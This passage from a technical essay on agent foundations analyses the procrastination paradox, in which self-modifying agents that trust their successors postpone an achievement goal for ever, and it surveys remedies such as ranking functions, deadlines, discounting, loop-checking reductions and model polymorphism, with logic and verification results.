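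So the agent waits. Its successor reasons the same way and waits too, as does every agent after that, so no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The tank could overflow only if there were a first step that broke the invariant. If nobody ever presses the button, there is no such step, even though each agent here seems to do what the tank's agents did, checking its own step and relying on its successor to do the same. "Someone after me will press it" is false for the first agent because it is false for the second, false for the second because it is false for the third, and so on.

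### The button in a suggester-verifier agent

The suggester-verifier design can express this reasoning almost unchanged. Every step looks the same to the agent, so we can leave out the observation. Pressing the button is worth 1, and the fallback is to press it. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's copy makes of the situation. If π is the action that this design chooses,

EU(press) = 1 and EU(wait) = EU(π).

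To get waiting past the verifier, the suggester has to prove that it is at least as good as pressing. The three premises from the general argument are all available if the theory T contains its own soundness schema:

1. The successor's behaviour determines the value of waiting. This is the equation EU(wait) = EU(π).
2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's. Both fallbacks are to press, so both are worth 1.
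3. The successor does at least as well as its own fallback. It either uses the fallback or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and by the soundness schema what T proves is true.

Therefore, EU(wait) ≥ 1. The verifier accepts the proof, the agent waits, and the suggester can submit the same proof at every later step.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal reasoning behind this result requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and does not depend on how the agent works. This suggests that the result does not arise merely because a theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent.

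If T is ZFC, the third premise is no longer provable, so this proof fails. If the suggester finds no other proof, the agent presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and they warn that any way of overcoming the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

Properly defined, EU(wait) is 1 if some later copy presses the button and 0 otherwise. If the suggester found a proof in ZFC that EU(wait) = 1, the agent would wait, and since every step is the same, it would wait for ever. ZFC can prove this by going through the agent's calculation once, so it would also prove that EU(wait) = 0. So if ZFC is consistent, the suggester never finds such a proof, and the agent presses the button.

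But an agent that presses the button now would also have pressed it one step later. Waiting once would have done no harm, so the sentence "EU(wait) = 1" is true after all. The agent does the right thing only because it can't find a proof of this true sentence. (Gödel's proof of his first theorem uses a sentence of much the same kind, which is true because the theory does not prove it.)

A similar puzzle arises with messages. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* considers a sender that wants a receiver to learn a bit eventually, and that sends the bit only if the receiver would not learn it otherwise. One way to resolve what the paper calls the procrastinator paradox is to assume that an action not performed now will never be performed, which makes it critical to perform the action now. In the setting where the paper proves that this works, the sender sends the bit in every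 round. Like the agent that uses ZFC, this sender achieves its goal because it does not rely on its later self, but for the same reason it can never postpone acting.

### Two equations

The reasoning goes wrong at the equation EU(wait) = EU(π). If the agent waits, π is "wait", and the equation becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which every number satisfies, including 1. Checking the equation step by step therefore can't reveal that the true value of waiting for ever is 0.

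The definition of a checked agent also had more than one solution, but the right one there was the largest, whereas for achievement goals it is the smallest. A system with two states shows this. The button is either off, meaning that nobody has pressed it yet, or on. Off leads to off because the agent in charge always waits, and on leads to on because the button stays on once pressed.

Suppose first that pressing the button is forbidden. We want the set of states from which nobody ever breaks the prohibition. A state belongs to this set X exactly if

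the button is off now, and the next state is in X.

Suppose instead that pressing it is the goal. We want the set of states from which the agents achieve the goal, counting the goal as achieved if the button is already on. A state belongs to this set X exactly if

the button is on now, or the next state is in X.

There are only four sets to try.

| X | Solves the equation for the prohibition? | Solves the equation for the goal? |
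|---|---|---|
| no states | yes | no |
| off | yes (correct) | no |
| on | no | yes (correct) |
| off and on | no | yes |

Starting from off, an agent that always waits keeps the prohibition but does not achieve the goal, so the larger solution is correct for the prohibition and the smaller one for the goal. The larger solution includes off because off leads to off, which is in the set, and the procrastinating agent makes the same argument.

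A set of states solves one of the two equations exactly when the states outside it solve the other. The same is true for sets of whole histories. If "safe now, and the rest is safe" holds at every step of a history, that history is safe throughout. But "pressed now, or the rest contains a press" can hold at every step of an endless wait with no press, if we start by supposing that the wait contains one.

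Step-by-step arguments prove only that something belongs to the largest solution. That was enough for the two tank agents, where each counted as checked because the other did. But if agent A will press the button only because B will, and B only because A will, both may never press it.

To show that a state belongs to the smallest solution, we have to build the solution up from nothing. For the button, the first stage contains only the state "on", the second adds the states that lead to "on" in one step, and so on. If the agent always waits, the second stage adds nothing and "off" is never included. If the agent presses the button when it is off, the second stage adds "off". A state added at stage k + 1 is k steps away from success, so a proof of achievement has to supply such a count, which the one-step obligation doesn't require.

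### Can an endless sequence of theories avoid the paradox?

The consistency waterfall avoided Gödel's theorem by giving every generation a different theory. Agents could similarly trust their successors about goals of any kind if they used an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next. Such sequences exist. Fallenstein credits one to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and adds that its theories are consistent but unsound.

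A theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that this was no accident. *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from the December 2013 workshop, states that if each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all of its theorems hold. The standard model of arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model has additional "numbers" larger than all of these. A theory with only nonstandard models may be consistent, but it proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

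One can prove the theorem by turning the story of the button into arithmetic. Agent n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will. Let Press(n) stand for "agent n presses the button", let Later(n) stand for "some agent after n presses it", and write □ₙ for provability in Tₙ. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a formula for which PA proves

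Press(n) ↔ ¬□ₙLater(n).

Now we reason inside Tₙ about agent n + 1.

- If agent n + 1 presses the button, then some agent after n presses it, so Later(n) holds.
- If agent n + 1 does not press it, then Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n + 1). By the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, Later(n + 1) is true. An agent after n + 1 is also an agent after n, so Later(n) holds again.

So Tₙ proves Later(n). The same holds for every n, so every agent waits. But then Later(n) is false for every n. Each Tₙ therefore proves a false statement about the natural numbers, which means the standard model is not a model of Tₙ.

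In the nonstandard models, an agent does press the button, but its number is larger than every ordinary number. This is why the theories can remain consistent. Each agent believes that a later one will press the button, and no finite number of steps without a press refutes that belief.

Łełyk and Walsh describe another sequence with this defect, due to Albert Visser. In that sequence, Tₙ asserts the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. Here we can name a falsehood that every theory proves, the sentence A, "ZF is inconsistent". Suppose PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves A. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves A, and with the soundness schema it concludes A. (If Tₙ lacks the schema, some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and Tₙ can prove A by exhibiting it.) PA can carry out this reasoning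 for all n, so by Löb's theorem PA proves, without that supposition, that every theory in the sequence proves A. The agents in effect believe that the sequence of trusting theories ends after finitely many steps, although it never ends if ZF is consistent.

The proof of the theorem assumes that arithmetic can express "the nth theory proves φ", because the n in □ₙ is a variable in the formula for Press(n). The note did not list this assumption, and one of the people behind the workshop's results conceded the point when a reader raised it online. This is a weak assumption for agents. If each agent builds the next, and the world is computable and deterministic, one can find the theory of agent n by simulating the world until agent n is in charge. The sequence of theories is then computable, which is more than the proof needs.

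### How much trust is too much?

The full soundness schema covers sentences of every form, but the proof applied it only to sentences of the form Later(n). We can work out what form that is. Agent n presses the button if no proof of Later(n) exists, so Press(n) says that for every number k, k does not code such a proof. This is a Π1 sentence. Later(n) states that there is a number m > n for which Press(m) holds, so it has the form

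there is an m such that, for every k, a checkable condition holds.

Sentences of this form are called Σ2. The number counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers. Σ means the first block is "there is", and Π means it is "for every". A Σ1 sentence says that there is a number with a checkable property, and a Π2 sentence says that for every number there is another in some checkable relation to it.

For a computable sequence, the proof therefore needs only soundness for Σ2 sentences, and it shows that every theory in the sequence proves a false Σ2 sentence. So there is no computable sequence of Σ2-sound extensions of PA in which each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh proved this for extensions of a much weaker arithmetic than PA.

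Logicians usually state such results in terms of n-consistency. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₙ sentence. Łełyk and Walsh recall that this is equivalent to soundness for Σₙ sentences and also to soundness for Πₙ₊₁ sentences. The first three levels look like this when we apply them to goals in a computable world:

| Level | Sound for | Example of a goal | Is there a computable sequence in which each theory has this property and proves that the next one has it? |
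|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | The tank never overflows | Yes |
| 1-consistency | Σ1 and Π2 | Some agent presses the button; every request gets an answer | Yes |
| 2-consistency | Σ2 and Π3 | From some day on, the tank stays below half full | No |

Pakhomov and Walsh also proved the "yes" in the second row. The boundary therefore lies between 1-consistency and 2-consistency, and no level on this scale is still open.

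Łełyk and Walsh's method of proof makes it clearer why the boundary is there. Let D be the statement that there is a computable sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Take a weak arithmetic B that all the theories contain, and reason in B + D. By D, there is such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. The sentence "from T₁ onwards, each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" is Π2, since it asserts that for every n there is a proof. It is true and T₀ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with it. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with the claim that the sequence starting at T₁ is of the kind D describes, and therefore with D. Because T₀ contains B, B + D is consistent.

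We have proved the consistency of B + D inside B + D. By Gödel's second theorem, B + D is therefore inconsistent, so no such sequence exists. If the theories were only 1-consistent, a step in the middle of the argument would fail, because a 1-consistent theory can be inconsistent with a true Π2 sentence.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a sequence too complicated for a program to generate might do better. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the answer depends on how one describes the sequence. If a formula has to specify which sentences are axioms of the nth theory, a Π1 formula can describe a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent, but no Σ1 formula can. If the formula has to pick out a program that lists the axioms, and each theory has to use that formula to identify the next, a Π2 formula can do it but no Σ2 formula can. Similar results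 hold at every higher level. So a sequence exists for any fixed level of trust if we allow sufficiently complicated ones. But an agent can't use such a sequence to design its successors, because no program can work out in general which theory comes next.

The theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong rules out definable sequences however complicated their definitions are. A more complicated definition makes the sentence Later(n) more complicated, but the full soundness schema still covers it. For one still stronger kind of trust, even undefinable sequences are impossible. Pakhomov and Walsh consider soundness for statements that begin with "for every set of numbers" and otherwise talk only about numbers. If each theory in a sequence is sound in this sense and proves that the next one is, the sequence must end after finitely many steps. Agents that needed this much trust would again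 be limited to the descending stack of theories and its countdown.

### Agents that stop searching

The second row of the table may be surprising because it includes the goal of pressing the button. The difference is in the agents. An agent that presses the button exactly when no proof of Later(n) exists is an idealisation, since no program can search infinitely many texts and then act on the result. A real agent stops searching at some point.

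Suppose agent n searches all proofs of up to L(n) symbols, where L is a fixed function such as 2ⁿ, and presses the button if none of them proves Later(n). A finite check now determines whether it presses, so Later(n) is only a Σ1 sentence. The agents can then use the sequence described by Walsh, in which every theory is Σ1-sound and proves that the next one is.

As before, Tₙ proves Later(n). But Tₙ is now Σ1-sound, so Later(n) is true and some later agent m presses the button. Agent m does so even though its own theory proves Later(m), so it must have stopped searching before it found the proof.

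This happens again and again, because Later(n) is true for every n. It also happens for any limit L that the theories can prove to have a value for every n, however fast L grows. So for every such limit, the shortest proof that a successor is trustworthy must sometimes exceed it. If the proofs always fitted within the limit, every agent would find such a proof and wait, nobody would press the button, and the theories would not be Σ1-sound.

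So the theorem does not rule out the goal "some agent presses the button" for agents with limited time. But I don't find this a satisfying way to get the button pressed, because an agent presses when it fails to find a proof that it doesn't need to, and the argument gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. The argument also depends on theories in which "my successor's theory is 1-consistent" is sometimes extremely hard to prove, which is awkward for agents that must prove it before they hand over.

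The theorem rules out an endless computable sequence in which each parent trusts all of its successor's Σ2 conclusions and those conclusions stay true. This affects goals such as "from some day on, the tank stays below half full", where a parent has to rely on a proof about the whole future after an unspecified date. A parent may still be able to prove directly that a particular goal of this kind will be met, using what it knows about the tank and the first few agents, but it can't rely on a general rule that whatever its successor proves about such goals is true.

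### Probabilities and oracles

These difficulties may seem to come from using proofs. Demski and colleagues, for example, hope to avoid Löb's theorem by using probability instead of logic. Paul Christiano and others tried something like this in 2013. Their system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. If a sentence's probability is strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is. The system's statements about its own probabilities can therefore be accurate to any degree of precision, but not exact, and this inexactness keeps the system consistent.

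The system was meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. Fallenstein's technical report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic* gives the argument.

A version with reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's system, is easier to follow. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and returns whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above or below p. The program can toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, which lets it avoid contradicting itself.

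Let Bₙ be a program that is supposed to output 1 if agent n or any later agent presses the button. It cannot check every later agent, because it might never finish. Instead, it outputs 1 if agent n presses the button or if Bₙ₊₁ would output 1, and it queries the oracle about Bₙ₊₁. Agent n also queries the oracle about Bₙ₊₁. The agent must press the button if Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability below 1, and may press it or not if that probability is exactly 1.

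Suppose that Bₙ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does Bₙ₊₁, because Bₙ is at least as likely to output 1 as Bₙ₊₁ is. So agent n must press the button, which means that Bₙ outputs 1 with probability 1, contradicting the assumption. Every Bₙ therefore outputs 1 with probability 1, and according to the oracle, somebody is certain to press the button.

This leaves every agent free to wait. If they all do, each Bₙ still outputs 1, because Bₙ₊₁ does. This is again the larger solution of "pressed now, or the rest contains a press". It would be equally consistent for all the agents to press the button, so the oracle doesn't force them to procrastinate, but nothing in the set-up favours pressing. A program that checked the agents one by one for a press would not have this problem, because it would never output 1 if they all waited forever.

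### Is an endless task realistic?

Readers of this work have objected online that nobody passes a task on forever in practice. A finite universe has a last agent, and if the agents know which one it is, that agent can't wait. Many ways of making decisions fail when a choice can always be put off without penalty, so the problem may be infinite tasks rather than the agents' reasoning. And a task with a deadline is a prohibition on missing it, so the ordinary argument applies.

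One reply is that a person sees immediately that the button gets pressed only if somebody presses it, even if there are infinitely many chances. A formal system that misses this does not capture how people reason about such cases, and relying on it for an agent that redesigns itself would be unwise. This seems to me a fairly weak reason to worry about boilers and tanks, because a designer does not need a correct theory of infinite tasks if the agents never face one.

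A better reply is that each agent can make the mistake in one step, and the chain needs to be infinite only in the agents' model of the world. Suppose the hardware will fail after a thousand steps, but the agents assume that there will always be a successor. The first agent concludes that it may wait, and so do the other 999. The hardware then fails with the button unpressed, because the agents made an assumption that engineers routinely make when they describe a system that should run indefinitely.

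Instructions without a deadline are common too. An operator might tell the boiler controller to repair a worn valve when it gets the chance, or to hand the boiler back to its human operators once the tests are finished. A controller that reasons like the agents with the button could keep the pressure below ten bar through every later generation without ever repairing the valve or handing back the boiler.

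## What must be added before an achievement goal can be passed on?

The controller that never repairs its valve can wait forever because no quantity has to run out while it waits. A step-by-step argument can show that an achievement goal will be met if each agent passes on both the goal and a quantity that must decrease at every step and cannot decrease forever. Agents can also replace the goal with a prohibition, discount late successes, or limit how far they trust their successors.

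### A quantity that has to fall

Alan Turing used a decreasing quantity to show that a program stops in 1949, and Floyd did the same in his 1967 paper on flowcharts. A ranking function r gives every state a rank from a well-founded set, which is an ordered set where no sequence can decrease forever. The natural numbers are well-founded, since a sequence that starts at 5 can decrease at most five times. The positive fractions are not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... decreases forever.

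Let I be an inductive invariant. For an achievement goal, the one-step obligation becomes:

if s satisfies I and the goal is still unreached, then every state that could result from the action satisfies I, and either reaches the goal or has a lower rank than s.

In symbols:

I(s) ∧ ¬Goal(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → I(s′) ∧ (Goal(s′) ∨ r(s′) < r(s))

If the agents never reached the goal, the ranks r(s₀), r(s₁), r(s₂), … would decrease forever, which is impossible in a well-founded set.

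Suppose each agent at the button now has a counter, and the first agent's counter is 5. An agent whose counter is above 0 may either press the button or wait and install a successor with a lower counter. An agent whose counter is 0 must press. The delay is longest when the counter drops by one each time, in which case five agents wait and the sixth presses.

This works only if the successors follow the same rule. Suppose the agent with counter 1 installs a successor with counter 0 whose program lets it reset the counter to 5. The successor resets it and waits, so the counters run 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 5, 4 and so on, and no agent ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox again, with a loop of six steps instead of one.

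The invariant therefore has to protect the counter. As with the tank, it can require the installed agent to contain a checking routine V, which in this case blocks any successor that lacks V or whose counter is not lower than the installed agent's. Other parts of the system must not raise the counter either. For example, a controller that restores last night's backup may also restore last night's higher counter.

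The invariant also has to include the fact that the button works. If the agent with counter 0 finds it broken, requiring the agent to press it doesn't help. The changed obligation exposes this problem because a stuck process repeats its last state, so the rank does not fall.

Once there is a ranking function, the agents need only pass on a prohibition against taking any step that neither reaches the goal nor lowers the rank. They can pass it on in any of the ways already described, including the consistency waterfall. The designers have to prove only once that the ranks cannot fall for ever.

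### Deadlines

With a counter that starts at 5, the agents can never reach step 6 with the button unpressed. To prove this prohibition, let t be the number of steps so far and n the current counter, and take as the invariant

the button is pressed, or t + n ≤ 5.

At the start, t + n is 0 + 5 = 5. Waiting raises t by 1 and lowers n by at least 1, so t + n does not rise. Since n is never negative, t cannot reach 6 while the button is unpressed.

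Any designer who can name a last acceptable step N can do the same, and the prohibition is then "never reach step N unpressed".

The descending stack of theories already contains such a counter, because the agent in T₀ has no successor that it can trust to press the button. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answers a reviewer who suggested this approach, with enough soundness axioms for any finite number of generations. He says that finite approaches help in a sense but do not get at the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to understand how a reasoner can trust itself at all, and was not planning to run agents of this kind. A large finite number of generations may still be enough for someone who only wants the button pressed.

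But the designers have to choose N in advance. If N is too large, the guarantee has little practical value, since a billion steps of one second each take almost 32 years. If it is too small, the agents may have to act at a bad moment. Suppose the boiler controller can repair its valve safely only while the pressure is low, and the pressure is high when the deadline arrives. The controller must then break one of its two prohibitions, whereas a goal without a deadline would have let it wait.

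A ranking function doesn't have to set a deadline. The rank can be a pair of numbers, ordered by the first number and then by the second, so that (0, 1,000,000) is lower than (1, 0). An agent at (1, 0) that is waiting for a spare part can hand over the rank (0, b) for any b it chooses, perhaps after the supplier has named a delivery date. Its successors then count down from b. This ordering is well-founded, so an agent eventually acts, but no N chosen at the start is large enough for every possible b. Agents that start at (3, 0) can choose a new b three times.

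More elaborate ranks allow more freedom, but only if the designers' theory can prove that the ranks are well-founded. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this for some well-founded orderings, such as one that ranks the monsters in the hydra game so that every cut lowers the rank.

### Waiting for something outside the agent's control

Sometimes an agent can't count down because it is waiting for something else to happen. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) shows how to find a rank in such cases. Its main example is the ticket protocol, in which threads (parts of a program that run side by side) take numbered tickets and enter a critical section in numerical order. The goal is that every waiting thread eventually enters. The proof assumes that the scheduler keeps giving every thread turns, but sets no limit on how long a thread may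 wait for one.

The method starts by supposing that some thread x waits for ever, and then shows that the supposed history must end. Its rank has four parts, compared in this order:

1. the number of steps until x starts the wait that never ends;
2. the number of tickets between the one now being served and x's own;
3. whether the critical section is empty;
4. the number of steps until the scheduler next runs the thread whose ticket has come up.

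Every step lowers this rank. For example, the second part falls when a thread leaves the critical section, and the fourth falls while the threads wait for the next one to enter. No thread has access to the values of the first and fourth parts, which the paper calls timers. These values only have to be finite. The assumption about the scheduler guarantees that the fourth is finite, so the proof would fail without that assumption.

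For the valve, the corresponding assumption is that the pressure keeps returning to a low level. The controller then needs no deadline, but it needs a rule that it repairs the valve during one of these periods of low pressure. If it can let any number of them pass, the number of steps until the next one is not a suitable rank, because that number goes back up each time one passes.

A queue of jobs can go wrong in a similar way. *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2018) studies systems with infinitely many possible states, such as protocols that can create new threads while they run. It describes a bug that puts each new thread at the front of the queue, so an old thread can wait for ever because new ones keep arriving ahead of it. The valve repair would be held up in the same way if every successor put an urgent job of its own ahead of it. Each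 of those jobs might get done, but the number of jobs ahead of the repair would never reach zero. The invariant would have to stop successors from adding jobs ahead of old ones, or at least limit how often they may.

### Looking for loops

Engineers can also turn an achievement goal into a prohibition without choosing a deadline by hand or finding a ranking function. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) presents a method developed for model checkers, which are programs that search through a system's possible states. If a system has finitely many states, a history that never reaches the goal must eventually repeat a state. Conversely, if the system can return to an earlier state without having reached the goal, it can repeat that loop forever. So the goal is guaranteed exactly when no history repeats a state before reaching it.

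One version of the idea uses a deadline equal to the number of states. Biere and colleagues illustrate it with a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and so on. The goal is a fifth state, −1, which the counter never reaches. After five steps the counter must have repeated a state, so a checker can report that the goal has failed. In a finite system, checking this deadline gives the same result as checking the original goal, but it is very inefficient. A controller with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so its deadline would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

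Their main method instead lets the checker save one state at any moment and keep one extra bit that records whether the system has reached the goal. The prohibition is "never return to the saved state with the bit still off", and the checker tries every choice of state to save. They prove that the original system satisfies its goal if and only if the extended system satisfies this prohibition. An agent that waits and leaves an exact copy of itself in the same situation fails the check after one step.

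In an infinite system, however, agents can procrastinate without closing a loop. Suppose each agent adds 1 to its version number before it hands over, as the agents in the consistency waterfall do with the index of their theory. No state occurs twice, and nobody presses the button. Padon and colleagues therefore look for repetitions in a simplified view of the state, which keeps only a finite set of objects, chosen separately for each history. In the button example, the simplified view might leave out the version number, which would make the loop visible.

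If the simplified view never repeats in the forbidden way, the system reaches its goal. But a system can also reach its goal when the view does repeat that way, because it may be making progress in something the view leaves out. Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues acknowledge in *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* that some systems satisfy the original goal but not the resulting prohibition. Under the translation for finite systems, an agent satisfies the goal exactly when it satisfies the prohibition, but the translation for infinite systems may reject agents that would have succeeded.

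Padon and colleagues accept this because there are better tools for finding inductive invariants than for finding ranking functions. They used their method to prove liveness for several protocols, including Stoppable Paxos, which previously had only an informal proof of about three pages.

### Making delay expensive

Fallenstein and Soares avoid the paradox by discounting, which means giving later steps less weight. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a. Let γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on be positive weights with a finite sum, and let f be the fallback action. The target theorem becomes

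Σ γₜ·u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ·u(f, t),

where both sums run over all t from 0 onwards.

This compares two infinite sums, so it might seem that no finite calculation could refute it. But the utilities are at most 1, so everything after step M can add no more than the remaining weights. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the statement that, for all M and N,

[Σ γₜ·u(a, t) for t ≤ M] + [Σ γₜ for t > M] ≥ [Σ γₜ·u(f, t) for t ≤ N].

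On the left side, we assume that action a brings the best possible results after step M, and on the right side, that the fallback brings nothing after step N. These assumptions can only make the left side larger and the right side smaller, so if the target theorem is true, the new inequality holds for all M and N. Conversely, if the new inequality holds for all M and N, we can let both grow without limit, and the remaining weights shrink to zero, which leaves the target theorem.

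If a program can calculate the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights as exact fractions, it can check the new inequality for any given M and N. The target theorem is then equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so if the successor proves the theorem, a parent in the consistency waterfall can conclude that it is true.

To apply this to the button, let the weight of step t be 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ, so that the weights add up to 1. Let each step have utility 1 if an agent has pressed the button by then, and 0 otherwise. Pressing the button t steps from now is then worth 0.9ᵗ, so pressing now is worth 1. Never pressing is worth 0.

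To check whether waiting is at least as good as pressing now, let M = 0 and N = 21. If the agent waits, it gets nothing at step 0 and the remaining weights add up to 0.9, so the left side is 0.9. If it presses, its utility through step 21 is 1 − 0.9²², or about 0.9015, so the inequality fails.

This calculation doesn't depend on what later agents do, and any theory with basic arithmetic can carry it out. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing now, so the agent presses. Discounting also fixes the equation that caused the problem. For an agent that always waits, the equation becomes EU(wait) = 0.9 × EU(wait), whose only solution is 0.

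A discounting agent can still wait if it gains enough from waiting. Suppose a press with the present equipment is worth only 0.5, but better equipment may become available that would make a press at any later step worth the full utility of 1 before discounting. A press t steps from now is then worth at most 0.9ᵗ, which is about 0.53 for t = 6 and 0.48 for t = 7. If the world involves no chance and a consistent theory proves that waiting is as good as pressing now, some agent must press within six steps. The discount rate in effect sets a deadline, which also depends on the value of pressing now.

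The drawback is that discounting changes the agents' goal somewhat. At one step a second, a press a minute from now is worth about 0.002 (0.9⁶⁰) times as much as a press now. An agent would therefore rather take a 1% chance of pressing the button now than be certain of pressing it in a minute. Weights that shrink more slowly make this preference less extreme. Designers should keep prohibitions out of the discounted sum, because otherwise an overflow a minute away would count for just as little.

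### Trust that gets weaker by one

A discounting agent that uses the waterfall still has to change its theory at every step. Model polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff first called parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. One way to set it up is to add a symbol κ to Peano Arithmetic. It stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. The resulting theory T contains, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

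κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

So if T proves something about κ, the agent may conclude that it holds for κ − 1, provided that κ is not 0.

This theory refers to its own proofs, as the inconsistent theory with its own soundness schema did, but it is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms assert nothing, so all the axioms of T are true. If κ is 1, the new axioms require that whatever T proves about κ be true of 0, and it is, because all the axioms of T are true when κ is 0. The same argument applies to 2, 3, and so on, so the axioms of T are true whatever number κ stands for. T cannot prove that κ is above 0, so the new axioms do not let it prove its own consistency.

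Let Safe(t, v) mean that agent v and all its successors through t replacements keep the prohibition. Suppose v installs a successor w only if T proves Safe(κ, w). Then v can install an exact copy of itself only if T proves Safe(κ, v).

- If κ is 0, only v's own behaviour matters, and T can prove that it is safe from v's code.
- If κ is above 0, any w that v installs comes with a proof of Safe(κ, w). By the axiom, Safe(κ − 1, w) is true. So v is safe, and its successor is safe for κ − 1 further replacements, which makes κ in all.

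T therefore proves Safe(κ, v), and v can install a copy of itself, which can do the same. The axiom reduces κ by 1, but the agents have also used up one replacement. Designers who accept T for every value of κ can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of replacements.

The same agents do not procrastinate. Suppose an agent may wait only if T proves that some agent will press the button within κ replacements. Since κ may be 0, the proof has to cover the case in which the agent has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself. An agent that waits does not press it, so T cannot prove that waiting is acceptable.

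This keeps agents from waiting forever, but it doesn't specify how long they may wait. To postpone the press, they still need a ranking function. Model polymorphism lets them keep the same theory while the rank falls.

It does not give an agent complete trust in its successor either. If a successor proves a goal G that does not mention κ, the parent can conclude only that G holds if κ is above 0. *Vingean reflection* describes such an agent as trusting itself on only some of its goals.

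The limit appears when an agent meets a copy of itself that has already made the decision the agent now faces. Suppose the copy chose action b after proving that b is safe for κ steps. The agent would like to save time by doing b too, but the axiom tells it only that b is safe for κ − 1 steps, and its rule requires κ. If the copy were making the next decision instead, κ − 1 would be enough, because one step would have passed. The agent can therefore trust a copy's future decisions, but it cannot rely on the copy's answer to the decision it faces now.

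One reader of *Vingean reflection* thought that agents should not copy decisions in this way. If someone reliable told an agent that it was about to do b, the agent could infer that b must be safe and then do it, whatever b was. The post was changed to require that the copy had worked out the decision for itself. The reader argued that for every decision, some particular agent has to check it instead of passing the job on, and he thought model polymorphism was on the right track for this reason.

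*Vingean reflection* also asks whether an agent would rather shut itself down than continue unchanged because it cannot prove it will remain safe. A model-polymorphic agent can continue, while an agent in the waterfall has to edit its theory first. Yudkowsky objected that model polymorphism passes this test only technically. The agent trusts its later self only because that self comes later, so the passage of time makes the change that an agent in the waterfall has to make by editing its theory.

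### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of model polymorphism in the theorem prover HOL4. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, the designers need to establish only once that the mechanism's proofs can be trusted. If an update may change the mechanism, each version needs an argument for trusting proofs, and the next version must be able to reuse that argument.

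HOL cannot prove its own soundness, so they add assumptions about very large infinite sets. Let LCA(t) be, roughly, the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Their theorem has the following form:

if HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The agent must assume one more large cardinal than the proof it relies on does. But installing v uses up one replacement, so the two changes cancel out and v can use the same theorem for its own successor. The name "model polymorphism" comes from the fact that the proof may use a different model of HOL for each t.

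Their program can produce this theorem for other predicates in place of Safe, with some technical restrictions. Applying it to any number of replacements requires assuming LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this is justified if ZFC is consistent with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity that set theorists sometimes assume.

They did not build the operating system. A reviewer quoted by Soares pointed out that they had no worked example of a self-replacing program, and apparently no program inside HOL that could check the proofs such a system would receive. Soares agreed, and reported in 2016 that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

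### Choosing a repair for the valve

Suppose the operator now wants to make sure the controller, or one of its successors, repairs the worn valve. The available methods require different sacrifices.

| Method | What it requires | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A last acceptable step | The freedom to wait beyond that step, even if the repair is then unsafe |
| Ranking function | A quantity that falls at every step until the repair, and an invariant that protects it | Successors that cannot show how their plans lower the rank |
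| Search for loops | A model of the whole system that a program can check | In infinite systems, some agents that would have made the repair |
| Discounting | Weights and utilities for every future step | Indifference to when the repair happens |
| Model polymorphism | A theory with κ, or large-cardinal assumptions in HOL | Full trust in a copy's answer to the present decision, and any postponement without a rank |

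A deadline is the simplest choice if the operator can guarantee a safe opportunity before the deadline, for example by scheduling a shutdown. If opportunities come at unpredictable times, a ranking function fits better. The operator could let the controller pass up at most three opportunities and forbid successors to raise that number. The repair would then depend on the pressure falling low enough at least four times and staying low each time for long enough to replace the valve.

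## Where can a chain of checked successors still go wrong?

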